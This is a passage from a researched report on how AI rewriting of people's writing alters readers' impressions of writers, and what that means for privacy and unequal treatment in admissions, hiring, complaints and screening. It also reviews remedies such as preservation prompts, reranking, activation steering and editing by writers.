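### Privacy or misrepresentation?

Removing personal cues from a text could protect its writer. Sourati and colleagues call these cues double-edged because researchers can use them to study personality and mental health, while others can use them for surveillance or discrimination. An employer who can't tell that an applicant is 60 can't reject her because of her age, and an advertiser can't target people based on a trait it can't detect.

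The fall in F1 from 0.694 to 0.623 gives a rough idea of how much protection rewriting offers. If we treat F1 as the share of correct guesses and assume that a person's writing samples are independent, someone trying to identify a writer's gender would need about 2.6 times as many samples to be equally sure. This would hinder someone who has a single email but make little difference to a company that holds years of messages.

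Even this estimate probably overstates how well rewriting protects the writer. It assumes that the snooper keeps using a classifier trained on unaided writing, but a determined snooper could collect rewritten texts and train a new one. Systems designed to hide who wrote a text, like those Arnold studied, add randomness to make this harder, while an ordinary request to polish an email does not. Rewriting also leaves the facts in place. The tenant's polished email still mentions her mother and the broken boiler, and if she used an online service, the company running it has also received her original draft.

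On the other hand, casual attempts to infer personal traits from text may fail even without rewriting. When the researchers asked a small general-purpose model, Llama 3.1 8B, to guess the speakers' gender without training it for the task, it scored 0.494, no better than chance. Larger and newer models may well do better.

In the UK experiment, AI assistance misrepresented writers' backgrounds as well as hiding them. Readers' answers shifted towards more education, more money and English as a first language, and Röttger and colleagues also found that readers' impressions of the writers became less accurate. If rewriting had only protected writers' privacy, readers would have become less sure of the writers' backgrounds, without their answers shifting in a particular direction.

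The average loss of accuracy is not spread evenly across writers. When rewriting makes everyone seem more like a native speaker, readers are right more often about native speakers and wrong more often about everyone else. Readers are unlikely to misjudge writers who already fit the privileged profile on these traits, but they may assume the wrong background for those who don't.

Whether changing what readers infer about a writer wrongs her depends partly on what she wanted. Someone applying for a job may be delighted if nobody notices that she is writing in a second language. Someone writing about her own experience of poverty may lose authority if she sounds rich, and someone asking for help may get less if she seems to be coping. The UK writers were happy for AI to make their writing clearer (average acceptance 80.8 out of 100). They were much less willing to let it make their politics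 seem more extreme (35.0), and they generally disliked the idea of it changing how readers saw their emotions or demographic background.

Yet the same writers mostly preferred the paragraphs that had these effects, and seldom edited them. They may have decided that the clarity was worth giving readers a mistaken impression of them. They may also have missed that impression, because a writer already knows who she is and can't easily read her own paragraph as a stranger would. Their preference is good evidence that they liked the text, but weaker evidence that they agreed to seem richer or more certain than they are.

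The evidence that rewriting misrepresents writers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it protects their privacy. The privacy benefit is modest and depends on nobody adapting their methods to rewritten text, whereas thousands of readers formed different impressions of writers from rewrites those writers had accepted. A writer who wants to conceal her background would do better to ask the model explicitly to do so and remove the revealing facts herself. A writer who wants readers to see her accurately has more reason to be careful, because she may prefer the version that misrepresents her.

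## How changed wording can lead to unequal treatment

Rewriting changes how someone is treated only if the new words change the reader's impression and that impression changes what the reader does. For example, a landlord might think better of a tenant after reading an email polished by a language model and still not fix the heating any sooner. The treatment is unequal only if the effect is also larger for one group than for another.

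The evidence gets weaker at each step from changed wording to unequal treatment. Rewriting clearly changes words, and the UK experiment is good evidence that it changes impressions. Some studies measured decisions, but most of them involve text that a model wrote from notes or don't separate rewriting from other uses of AI, and few compare decisions between groups.

### Trust and persuasion

In June 2026, Röttger and colleagues tested whether readers act on their impressions. In each of four rounds, 802 readers each received 20p and chose how much to give the writer of a political paragraph. The researchers told them the writer would get three times that amount and could return some of it, so giving more showed more trust. In a separate experiment, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it.

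The table shows how much more trust and persuasion AI-assisted paragraphs produced than the same writers' own paragraphs. "Small" and "large" refer to how much AI had changed earlier readers' ratings of the writer and text.

| Change in impression | Extra trust (pence out of 20) | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Small | +0.58 | no clear difference |
| Large | +2.49 | +2.87 |
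| All paragraphs | +1.56 | +1.41 |

People made these decisions, with real money in the trust game, so this is the best evidence that changed impressions matter. It doesn't prove that the impressions caused the decisions. The researchers picked the 200 pairs of paragraphs with the largest changes and the 200 with the smallest. AI changes impressions most when the original paragraph is weak, so the larger advantage may partly reflect weak originals.

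All the AI-assisted paragraphs in these two experiments were written from bullet points. Rewriting a full draft changed impressions about half as much, so if the gain in trust shrank in proportion, it would be 0.7p to 0.9p.

A difference between groups would probably be much smaller. In the earlier compression example, perceived confidence rose by about 7.4 points on average, and by 0.6 points more for women than for men. If the average rise came with 1.56p of extra trust, and trust rose in proportion to confidence, women would gain about 0.13p more than men.

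### Workplace emails with a model as judge

Rewriting had a much larger effect in a game from *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Players act as human resources officers and write difficult emails, such as one refusing a new engineer a private office without dampening his enthusiasm. GPT-4o plays the engineer, replies in character, and then judges whether the email achieved its goal.

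Emails written by people passed 23.5 percent of the time. When models rewrote them, the emails became more formal and empathetic, and those furthest from that style changed most. In the private-office scenario, nearly all human drafts passed after GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Haiku rewrote them, but only about 40 percent of the emails those models wrote from scratch passed.

Tact may explain GPT-4o's preference better than formality or empathy. The researchers scored tact out of 7, based on whether an email handles the situation without saying too much. GPT-4o's favorite emails in that scenario scored between 3.17 and 3.83. People's emails averaged 3.04, Claude's own averaged 4.28, and Claude's rewrites of people's emails averaged 3.89. Claude's overly delicate style seems to have brought people's blunt drafts close to the level of tact GPT-4o preferred.

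No person received or judged any of these emails, so the results are weak evidence about how a human manager would respond. They are most relevant to a company that lets a model sort or answer its mail. Even there, the outcome could depend on the model, because other models' judgments sometimes differed from GPT-4o's, and those of smaller models tended to favor blunter messages. GPT-4o also judged its own rewrites, which may have biased its judgments in their favor.

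### Job applications

A cover letter tailored to a job used to show that the applicant had made an effort. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), a study of coding jobs on Freelancer.com, concluded that such letters signaled workers' ability until language models disrupted the signal.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a large platform that gave some of its workers an AI cover-letter tool. Access to the tool made letters match job posts more closely. But the correlation between a close match and a callback fell by 52 percent, and employers gave more weight to work histories.

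In two field experiments described in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but the applicants did not get more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardized parts of the letter that had less influence on recruiters.

These findings concern how useful letters are to employers, so they are only indirect evidence of unequal treatment. A newcomer could once make up for a short work history with a careful letter. If employers rely more on work histories, people with short or interrupted ones could lose out, including young workers and parents returning to work. Widespread AI use could therefore harm even applicants who never use AI themselves.

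### University admissions

Admissions essays offer evidence about both wording and decisions. *Large language models, social demography, and hegemony* (Alvero, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used LIWC to compare essays written by about 46,000 applicants before ChatGPT's release with more than 25,000 essays written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One group of applicants had applied to the University of California and was entirely Latino, and the other had applied to an engineering school at a private university.

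The researchers took the LIWC measures on which two groups of applicants differed most and checked which group the models' essays resembled. The ranges cover both models and both sets of applicants.

| Groups compared | Group closer to the models | Share of measures on which it was closer |
|---|---|---|
| Parents' education | Applicants with a college-educated parent | 76–81% |
| Neighborhood | Areas with more friendships across social classes | 80–92% |
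| Gender | Men | 66–79% |

The gender result depends on the method. The researchers matched each GPT-3.5 essay to the most similar human essay across all 76 measures. In the University of California sample, women made up 62 percent of applicants but had written 72 percent of the matched essays. For GPT-4, women had written 45 percent of the matched essays.

The models' essays also differed more from every group's essays than the groups' essays differed from each other. If rewriting pulls essays towards the same style, all applicants' wording should shift in the same direction, and the wording of first-generation students (those whose parents have no degree) should shift most. This is only a prediction, because the models wrote these essays from scratch.

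Model-written essays can resemble those of privileged applicants without resembling those of successful ones. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025) applied trait classifiers to essays from several models. The classifiers attributed 74 to 90 percent of these essays to students with college-educated parents, compared with about half of the real essays. But they attributed 85 percent of GPT-3.5's essays and 93 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's to students with below-median grades.

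*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined real admissions decisions, using 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy. The study used GPTZero, a commercial detector whose "AI written" label includes human drafts that AI has rewritten. In 2025, 69.3 percent of international applicants and 38.6 percent of domestic applicants submitted at least one essay with that label, although the program banned AI.

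Essay quality rose after ChatGPT's release, particularly for international applicants. Yet in the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after the researchers adjusted for about 400 applicant characteristics. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.32 such essays on average, so their chance was about 3.5 points lower. Among applicants with equally good essays, the difference was about 6 points. Unmeasured traits of AI users could explain part of this.

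A penalty that is the same for every user can still lower one group's average score more if a larger share of that group are users. If international and domestic users each lost 3.5 points, then at the 2025 rates of use, international applicants would lose 2.4 points on average and domestic applicants would lose 1.4.

*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) compares richer and poorer applicants using 81,663 applications to a selective American university. The researchers treated applicants who qualified for a fee waiver as having lower incomes, and estimated how much of each essay's text resembled AI writing.

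| | Fee waiver | No fee waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI-like share of essay, 2024 | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| Admitted or waitlisted, 2020–2023 | 12.9% | 23.6% |
| Admitted or waitlisted, 2024 | 12.3% | 26.3% |
| Lower odds of admission with a 13% AI-like share | 22% | 11% |

Groups whose writing becomes more alike don't necessarily get more similar outcomes. By 2024, the two groups' essays had become more alike in word length and other surface features, but the admissions gap had grown from 10.7 to 14.0 percentage points.

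Lee and colleagues describe the penalty for lower-income applicants as about twice as large as the penalty for other applicants. This is true of odds, but the penalties are nearly equal in percentage points. At 2024 admission rates, 22 percent lower odds would reduce the fee-waiver group's rate from 12.3 to 9.8 percent, a loss of 2.5 points. For the other group, 11 percent lower odds would reduce the rate from 26.3 to 24.0 percent, a loss of 2.3 points.

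AI use also explains little of the 3.3-point increase in the gap. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, the two groups' average levels of AI-like text would account for less than one point, even if every association in the study were causal. The researchers warn that pandemic-era testing policies and the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on race in admissions could have affected the gap. A generic essay might also resemble AI writing and be less persuasive, whoever wrote it.

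### Suspicion of AI use

Admissions staff seem to mark down essays that they suspect are AI-written, whether or not they are right. Isley and colleagues asked five staff members to rate 100 essays, half of which an AI detector had classified as AI-written. Of the essays that staff thought were probably AI-written, the detector classified about a third as human-written. Staff gave lower ratings the more they suspected AI use, even among essays of similar measured quality, while actual AI authorship made no clear difference. An applicant who wrote her own essay could therefore get a lower rating because staff wrongly suspected AI use.

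Some groups may be more likely than others to be suspected of using AI. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed Americans press releases attributed to invented freelancers with different names and photographs. People had written all the texts, but the researchers replaced some words in half of them with longer, rarer ones, such as "affable" for "friendly".

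| Comparison | Share of judgments that AI wrote the text |
|---|---|
| Men and women | 42.2% and 35.3% |
| White and Black men | 40.2% and 37.2% |
| East Asian and White men | 42.0% and 35.1% |

The difference by race could easily be due to chance, and the difference by nationality was no longer significant once the analysis included writing style. The gender difference appeared mainly in the texts with fancier words. Rewriting tends to produce longer words, so it might expose men to more suspicion than women, at least in this kind of work.

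Participants' stated likelihood of hiring a freelancer fell from around 75 out of 100 when they were sure a person had written the text to around 40 when they were sure AI had. Kadoma and colleagues found no group differences in hiring, but they compared freelancers under equal suspicion, so their test would miss a disadvantage caused by suspecting one group more often. For men, that disadvantage would be at most about 2.4 points (6.9 percent of the 35-point drop). Participants may also have suspected AI because they disliked a text, in which case suspicion itself lowers the ratings by less than these figures suggest.

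AI-detection software can also be biased. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged as AI-generated 1.9 percent of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5 percent of posts from general forums. The detector is far too old to represent current ones, and some of the posts may have come from AI. Chambers and Kelley also cite a 2023 survey in which Black teenagers reported false accusations of AI use at twice the rate of white and Latino teenagers.

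Earlier studies found that detectors wrongly flagged second-language writers more often. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that most of these studies compare different people's texts, so topic and personal habits could explain some of the gap. A newer detector, GPTZero, did better in the admissions study. At its strictest setting, it flagged fewer than 1 percent of applicants from before ChatGPT's release, and the researchers found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often. At its loosest setting, which counts essays labeled as a mixture of human and AI writing, false alarms were about ten times as common.

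### Complaints and requests for help

The argument about complaints relies on evidence from other kinds of writing. Readers in the UK experiment saw less anger and more friendliness in AI-assisted paragraphs, and trusted the writers more. A landlord might likewise feel more goodwill towards a tenant who sends a polite email.

But he may also have 40 emails to answer and start with the ones that sound urgent. "I was disappointed not to receive a response" gives him less reason to hurry than "I am angry that you never called us back". Softer wording could therefore make him more sympathetic to the tenant but slower to answer her. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the reader is deciding how much to help or whom to help first.

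Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a customer dealing with a bureaucratic company may need very strong wording to get through, although they didn't test this. When they asked Qwen 3 to rewrite emails with the lowest possible empathy and formality, it failed unless they also supplied examples of blunt human emails. A model may therefore fail to keep a complaint angry even when the user asks it to.

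Softer wording might affect groups differently. It could protect members of a group that readers tend to see as aggressive, but people whose complaints readers tend to dismiss may need the strong wording that rewriting removes. Both effects are speculative, and researchers could test them by sending original and rewritten complaints to people who handle complaints.

### Mental-health screening

Screening programs that look for signs of distress in text could miss people whose messages a model has rewritten. In studies of personality and empathy, rewriting preserved the link between neuroticism and negative-emotion words, but in some tests it roughly halved the link between personal distress and affect words. Neither trait is a diagnosis, so these results are weak evidence about screening for depression.

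A program that acts only above a threshold can turn equal changes in wording into unequal changes in treatment. Suppose a clinic calls anyone whose message contains more than 4 percent negative-emotion words. The average is 2.4 percent in one group and 2.0 in another, and both groups have bell-shaped distributions with a standard deviation of 1 point. If rewriting lowers everyone's share by 0.5 points, the numbers change like this:

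| Group's original average | Calls per 1,000 people before | Calls per 1,000 people after | Calls lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 55 | 18 | 37 |
| 2.0% | 23 | 6 | 17 |

The group that used more negative words loses more than twice as many calls, although the shift is the same for both groups. The other group loses a slightly larger share of its calls, 73 percent compared with 67 percent.

The clinic could lower its threshold to 3.5 percent, but this would work only if everyone used AI rewriting. If some people write unaided, the old threshold misses distressed people who use rewriting, and the new one flags too many of those who don't. Groups that use AI at different rates would therefore get calls at different rates.

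### Three standards of fairness

Whether these changes in wording are unfair depends on what should be equal. One standard is that rewriting changes each group's wording by the same amount on average. Another is that a model rewrites identical drafts the same way, whoever wrote them. A third is that the groups have equally good outcomes after rewriting.

Consider an invented employer that dislikes hesitant cover letters. An applicant's chance of an interview is 40 percent, minus 10 points for each percentage point of tentative words. Second-language writers average 3.0 percent tentative words and first-language writers 2.0 percent, so their chances are 10 and 20 percent. Both groups are equally qualified. Here are four ways a model could rewrite their letters:

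| What the model does | Tentative words after (second-language, first-language) | Interview chances after | Equal shifts? | Same rewrite? | Equal outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 0.5 points from every letter | 2.5%, 1.5% | 15%, 25% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moves every letter halfway to 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.5% | 20%, 25% | No | Yes | No, but closer |
| Brings every letter to 1.5% | 1.5%, 1.5% | 25%, 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
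| Removes 1.5 points for second-language writers and 0.5 for others | 1.5%, 1.5% | 25%, 25% | No | No | Yes |

Compression occurs, for example, when a model moves every letter halfway toward the same style. This fails the test of equal shifts because second-language writers' letters change twice as much as other writers' letters, but it also halves the gap in interviews between the two groups. A researcher who measured only the shifts might report a bias against second-language writers, even though the rewriting helped them.

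This conflict arises whenever the groups start out unequal. With this employer, outcomes are equal only if the gap after rewriting is zero, so the difference in shifts must exactly cancel the original gap. Equal shifts would leave that gap unchanged.

A model that doesn't know who wrote each letter can achieve equal outcomes only by giving every letter the same share of tentative words. An applicant who was unsure whether her experience fitted the job would then sound as certain as everyone else. The alternative is to deliberately treat second-language writers differently, so that identical drafts from a first-language and a second-language writer get different rewrites.

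No rewriting rule can guarantee equal outcomes, because a recruiter who sees a foreign name or suspects AI use may reject a letter they would accept from someone else. Equal outcomes can also be the wrong goal. If one group contains more people in distress, a clinic that calls both groups equally often will miss more people who need help in that group. The clinic should compare how many distressed people it misses in each group.

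The same-rewrite standard is the most reasonable one to hold developers to, because they control the model and can check it with an identity-swap test. But a model can meet this standard and still do harm, such as by deleting "kindly" from everyone's emails when only some people use the word to show respect. Equal outcomes matter more to the people affected, though they depend on the reader as well as the model. Unequal shifts in wording are best treated as a reason to look for harm, because they don't show on their own which group is better off.

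### Does rewriting help disadvantaged writers most?

The best fairness argument for rewriting is that it offers the most to writers whose grammar distracts readers or whose dialect readers look down on. Rewriting may finally get readers to consider what these writers have to say, while fluent native speakers gain little from it.

Several findings support this. In the UK experiment, AI improved impressions most for writers whose own paragraphs had made the worst impression. By 2025, gains in grammar, style and clarity were about twice as large for international applicants to the master's program as for domestic ones. *Labor market signals* also found that weaker job applicants' cover letters improved most.

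Röttger and colleagues reply that unequal access to AI could widen existing inequalities. In the admissions studies, however, international and lower-income applicants used AI more than others did. Even so, access alone may not be enough. Among applicants whose essays showed signs of AI use, those with fee waivers wrote slightly shorter essays with a less varied vocabulary. They may have used the tools less effectively or started with weaker drafts.

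Another objection is that polished text becomes less useful as evidence once anyone can produce it. The 52 percent fall in the link between tailored letters and callbacks suggests that this is already happening. Weaker writers may then catch up when writing no longer matters much to employers, who turn instead to work histories, which a model can't honestly improve. This hurts people whose writing was their best qualification. Less is lost where good writing was never relevant to the job, because judging applicants by their writing shut out people who could have done the work.

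Rewriting can also remove anger or urgency that the reader needs to know about. Correcting the spelling in a repair request removes no needed information, but if the model also makes a freezing flat sound like a minor inconvenience, the tenants who rely on the model most may wait longest for heat.

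## Ways to reduce the changes, and what they cost

The tenant needs a model that fixes her spelling without changing how angry she sounds. Researchers have tried to get closer to this by wording the request differently, choosing among several outputs, altering the model's internal activity, and asking writers to edit. Some of these methods work fairly well, but they usually have drawbacks, such as producing text that writers like less. No published experiment seems to have measured whether any of them makes the shifts in emotional, cognitive or social words more equal across groups, so their effect on fairness mostly has to be inferred.

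### Asking the model to preserve the writer's voice

The easiest remedy is to add a phrase to the request. When van Nuenen asked models to improve a story while preserving "the author's voice and emotional tone", the average change across the 13 style markers was 32 percent smaller than with a request to preserve only the meaning. The reduction was 38 percent for GPT-5.4, 33 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

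The phrase affected some features much more than others. The table includes five extra markers that van Nuenen used to study how narrators relate to events.

| Feature | What rewriting usually does | How much smaller the change became |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses about actions and perceptions | Removes | 97% |
| Abstract nouns | Adds | 76% |
| Emotion words | Adds | about 55% |
| Phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" | Adds | 33% |
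| Phrases like "I walked" | Removes | 31% |
| Causal connectives, such as "because" | Removes | 17% |
| First-person pronouns | Removes | about 10–15% |
| Function words | Removes | about 10–15% |

Van Nuenen concludes that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. This mostly fits the table, but contractions and clauses about actions are clear exceptions. The models removed contractions under the ordinary request but left them at about their original level when asked to preserve the voice. It is safer to conclude that asking a model to preserve the voice reduces embellishment but does little to preserve "I" and "because".

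Asking Claude to preserve the author's voice also made different people's stories more alike than the ordinary request did. Van Nuenen compared the spread of 58 features before and after rewriting. Under the ordinary request, Claude narrowed the spread of 78 percent of them, and the median reduction in variance was 26 percent. With the voice instruction, it narrowed 95 percent of them, and the median reduction was 34 percent. The instruction did not increase the narrowing for GPT-5.4 and increased it only slightly for Gemini.

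In one story, the narrator felt "nothing but the purest form of happiness" after cheering up a stranger. Asked to preserve the author's voice, Claude rewrote this as "Not proud, not accomplished—just genuinely, quietly happy." Claude may have replaced the author's voice with a generic idea of a heartfelt voice. If so, an instruction can reduce the average change and still increase compression.

### Why preservation prompts gave different results

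Navneet and colleagues report that a preservation prompt reduced the loss of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English markers by 29 percent compared with a request to make the text "more professional". A plain request for better clarity and grammar reduced the loss by 19 percent. Adding words about cultural voice and regional expressions to that plain request lowered the average erasure rate from 9.3 to 8.2 percent, a further reduction of 12 percent, so most of the benefit came from not asking for professional prose.

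Models also sometimes kept a marker like "kindly" but lost the deference it expressed, which Navneet and colleagues call "false preservation." Mistral's rate of false preservation rose from 8 to 23 percent under the preservation prompt. The researchers didn't ask speakers of these varieties to judge the rewrites, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Röttger and colleagues had less success with a prompt. In a follow-up experiment with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, they added 113 words to the model's instructions, explaining that AI makes writers' political opinions seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and telling the model not to distort the writer's stance. AI assistance still raised perceived extremity by 6.2 points out of 100, compared with 7.4 points without the added instructions (p = 0.08).

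The instruction may still have had an effect despite that result. A p-value of 0.08 implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly no reduction to a reduction of about a third. The three studies' results may therefore be more consistent than they appear from the headline figures.

There are still good reasons to expect the stance instruction to work less well. Van Nuenen's models and those of Navneet and colleagues had a full draft, so they could preserve a feature by copying it. The models in the political experiment wrote from bullet points and had to infer how strongly the writer would have argued. Readers also judge extremity from a whole paragraph, so a model can't preserve it by keeping one particular word. The same instruction might work better on a finished draft.

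### Choosing among several versions

Röttger and colleagues also tried reranking, in which a model writes several versions and a program picks one. They used two reward models, which are models trained to score text, and the method had four steps:

1. They trained the first reward model to read a paragraph and predict where readers would place its writer's stance, from 0 (strongly against the proposal) to 100 (strongly for it). On new paragraphs its predictions were off by 6.2 points on average.
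2. They trained the second to predict the same rating for the paragraph a writer would produce unaided, using only her bullet points. Its average error was 9.3 points.
3. The writing model produced ten candidate paragraphs from the bullet points.
4. A program compared each candidate's predicted stance with the writer's and chose the candidate with the lowest penalty.

The penalty depends on how far each stance is from the midpoint of 50:

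> difference = |candidate's stance − 50| − |writer's stance − 50|

> penalty = weight × |difference|

The weight is 0.688 if the candidate seems more extreme than the writer and 0.448 otherwise. These are the shares of writers in the main study who objected to each kind of change.

Suppose the second reward model predicts that a writer's own paragraph would be rated 70, which is 20 points from the middle. Three invented candidates would score as follows:

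| Candidate's predicted stance | Distance from 50 | Difference | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 35 | +15 | 10.3 |
| 76 | 26 | +6 | 4.1 |
| 62 | 12 | −8 | 3.6 |

The program would choose the third candidate, although the second is closer to the writer's stance, because writers object more to seeming extreme than to seeming moderate. The formula also ignores which side a candidate takes, so a paragraph rated 30, which opposes the proposal, would get no penalty. A model working from the writer's own reasons will rarely switch sides, but basing the penalty on the stances themselves would be safer.

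Reranking cut the increase in perceived extremity by 54.6 percent, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent without reranking.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the drop to side effects of choosing less extreme paragraphs. Readers who found a writer more extreme also tended to find her more confident (r = 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). Choosing less extreme paragraphs therefore reduced the gains in confidence and clarity by about 27 percent each, and the gain in apparent knowledge by 17 percent. The prompting method used to produce ten varied candidates could also have made the paragraphs less appealing. Showing some writers a randomly chosen paragraph from the same ten would separate the two explanations.

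It is debatable whether the lower preference harms writers, since most had said they didn't want to seem more extreme. It certainly hurts companies that compete for users, and Röttger and colleagues warn that developers will have little incentive to offer less distorting tools unless someone resolves this trade-off.

Navneet and colleagues reranked actual rewrites with a simpler score:

> score = similarity to the original − 0.3 × share of markers lost

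For example, a rewrite with a similarity of 0.86 that loses two of three markers scores 0.66. A rewrite with a similarity of 0.80 that keeps all three scores 0.80, so it is chosen. Choosing the best of five rewrites this way reduced marker loss by 31 percent.

The same method could protect emotional or social wording. A program could run LIWC on the draft and on each rewrite, then choose the rewrite whose category shares are closest to the draft's. A full draft would also remove the need to guess how the writer would have sounded. Generating five or ten versions takes more computing time, though, and the choice depends on how accurately LIWC scores the text. If LIWC misses more of one group's words, that group's wording will get less protection.

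### Making the model copy certain phrases

A more direct approach is to mark phrases in the draft and constrain the model to copy them as it writes. Navneet and colleagues tried this on 200 texts and reduced marker loss by 47 percent, while similarity to the originals stayed within 2 percent of its usual level. Strict copying would have kept every marked phrase, so their constraint must have allowed some changes or missed some phrases. The test was also small, with only about 84 markers if these texts had them at the same rate as the full collection.

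The main drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which phrases to protect. A list of 108 markers from three varieties of English doesn't protect a habitual "be" or a family expression. It also protects phrases that some writers would want to correct, such as a German student's "discuss about".

Letting writers choose which phrases to keep would avoid some of these problems. Navneet and colleagues recommend a "keep my phrasing" option, though they didn't test one. The tenant could lock "I am angry that you never called us back" and let the model correct everything else. The program wouldn't need to infer her background, but she would have to know before the rewrite which words mattered to her.

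### Steering the model's internal activity

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested activation steering as a remedy. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed set of numbers to these activations while the model is writing, which shifts its behavior without retraining it.

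To find the right numbers, the researchers gave each model the beginnings of 7,000 tweets, both in African American English and in standard English translation. They subtracted the activations for the standard version from those for the dialect version and averaged the differences. The average is a "direction" that represents the change of dialect, because each pair has the same content and differences in topic largely cancel out.

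They then looked for the layers where this direction mattered most. They added random noise to the model's representation of the dialect words, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and checked which restorations made the model favor a dialect ending again. They steered the four layers with the strongest effect. They compared steering with putting four worked examples in the prompt and with further training (fine-tuning) on text that stayed in the same dialect. The table shows how often each model chose the African American English ending after a beginning in that dialect.

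| Model | No remedy (%) | Examples in the prompt (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | Steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 32.6 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 56.9 |
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 58.3 |
| Mistral | 29.5 | 36.3 | 41.6 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.3 | 48.1 | 53.7 | 65.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 43.8 | 51.6 | 50.9 | 66.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9 | 48.4 | 51.8 | 61.0 |

Steering worked best for every model, but the steered models still chose the standard ending between a third and half of the time. The size of the gain is more reliable than the percentages. In the main audit, Gemma 3 chose the dialect ending 63.4 percent of the time without any remedy, which is higher than its steered figure here. The steering test used a different set of tweets, but random sampling should not produce a 20-point difference with 2,000 tweets, so the two sets probably differed systematically.

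The comparison may also understate how much prompting can help. A second prompt, without examples, told the models to treat the two dialects as equivalent and judge only by meaning. A user would probably ask the model to match the writer's dialect instead.

The side effects were mostly small. After a standard English beginning, the models chose the standard ending at most three percentage points less often than before. Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics rose or fell by no more than 2.5 points. Perplexity on standard English rose by 19 percent for Phi-3 and by less than 5 percent for the other models. At the highest strength tested, Phi-4's choice of standard endings after standard beginnings fell from 89 to 68 percent, so the researchers used a lower strength.

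Three native speakers compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 tweets without knowing which was which. They judged the steered version a better match for the writer's dialect in 73.0 percent of cases and the unsteered version in 9.8 percent. They found the dialect exaggerated or forced in 5.1 percent of the steered versions and 35.2 percent of the unsteered ones. These ratings are encouraging, although the three speakers were members of the research team.

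All of these tests involved continuing a text. In rewriting, steering might help a model leave "ain't" alone, or it might make the model add dialect features the writer never used, the kind of imitation that made some Black users uncomfortable in interviews. Steering also requires access to a model's activations, so users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it themselves. The researchers warn that steering in the opposite direction could make the bias worse.

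### Leaving it to the writer

Writers can undo unwanted changes themselves, but in the main UK experiment they edited only 23 percent of the AI's paragraphs. The median edited paragraph remained 96 percent the same, measured by characters.

Röttger and colleagues tested warnings on 669 new writers. Some saw a pop-up before editing and again before choosing between the two paragraphs. It listed unwelcome effects ("AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme"), welcome ones such as clarity, or both. None of the three versions reliably changed how often people edited or which paragraph they preferred.

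The researchers conclude that ignorance of these effects is unlikely to explain why writers accept the text. This is plausible, but writers who know that AI tends to exaggerate opinions may still not notice which sentence exaggerates theirs. Only 154 to 185 people received each version of the warning, so the experiment could also have missed an increase of several percentage points in editing. A stronger test would show writers which words changed and point out where "maybe" has become "probably".

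*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* gives a better idea of what determined editing can achieve. Participants wrote texts such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. They wrote some alone. For the others, they listed details, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, and they edited it for at least two minutes to reflect their own style. The analysis covers 81 people and excludes anyone who never edited a draft, so it can't show how often people would choose to edit.

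The researchers measured style with embeddings from a model trained to recognize when two texts have the same author. On the tasks where participants cared most about style, the results were:

| Similarity of the draft to | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's unaided writing | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Text written by the model | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Editing therefore closed about two-fifths of the gap between the two scores, and the edited text was still closer to the model's style than to the participants' own. Participants restored some features much more than others. Their versions had five times as many contractions as the drafts, and some people changed American spellings to British ones or added religious language to a eulogy. But participants removed only 23 percent of the dashes and almost never removed words such as "guiding" and "exploring", which were common in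 the drafts and rare in their own writing.

Participants felt that the edited drafts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone did. They weren't necessarily wrong, because the researchers note that the embeddings may pick up features that people don't regard as part of their style. Most participants (58 of 81) said they would like to work this way again. The drawback may be for readers who know the writer well and notice differences in style that she missed.

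People whose writing is further from a model's default style have more editing to do. The study tested for this gap by comparing ten non-Hispanic White participants with 23 Hispanic or non-White participants who wanted their race or ethnicity to come across. The first drafts were much closer to the White participants' own writing with one style model (d = 1.08), but closer to the other group's with the style model used for the main results (d = −0.54).

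The published confidence intervals exclude zero in both cases, but they are about half as wide as they should be for 33 independent people, probably because each person contributed several texts. With wider intervals, the second result would be indistinguishable from zero, and the first would still depend on a style model that was worse at recognizing the participants' writing. The way compression works makes it plausible that some groups have more editing to do, but this study doesn't establish it.

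### What developers could report

Users can't easily test any of this for themselves, because one person's emails reveal nothing about how a model treats other groups. A developer could run the same tests on every new model and publish the results:

| Test | What the developer would do | What the results would show |
|---|---|---|
| Category shifts by group | Rewrite drafts from volunteers who state their own group, and publish each category's share before and after | Whether rewriting changes one group's words more |
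| Identity swap | Rewrite the same drafts with different stated authors, and with none | Whether the model responds to the writer's identity |
| Human checks | Ask readers, including speakers of the dialects involved, to judge originals and rewrites without knowing which is which | Whether the changes affect meaning or the impression of the writer |

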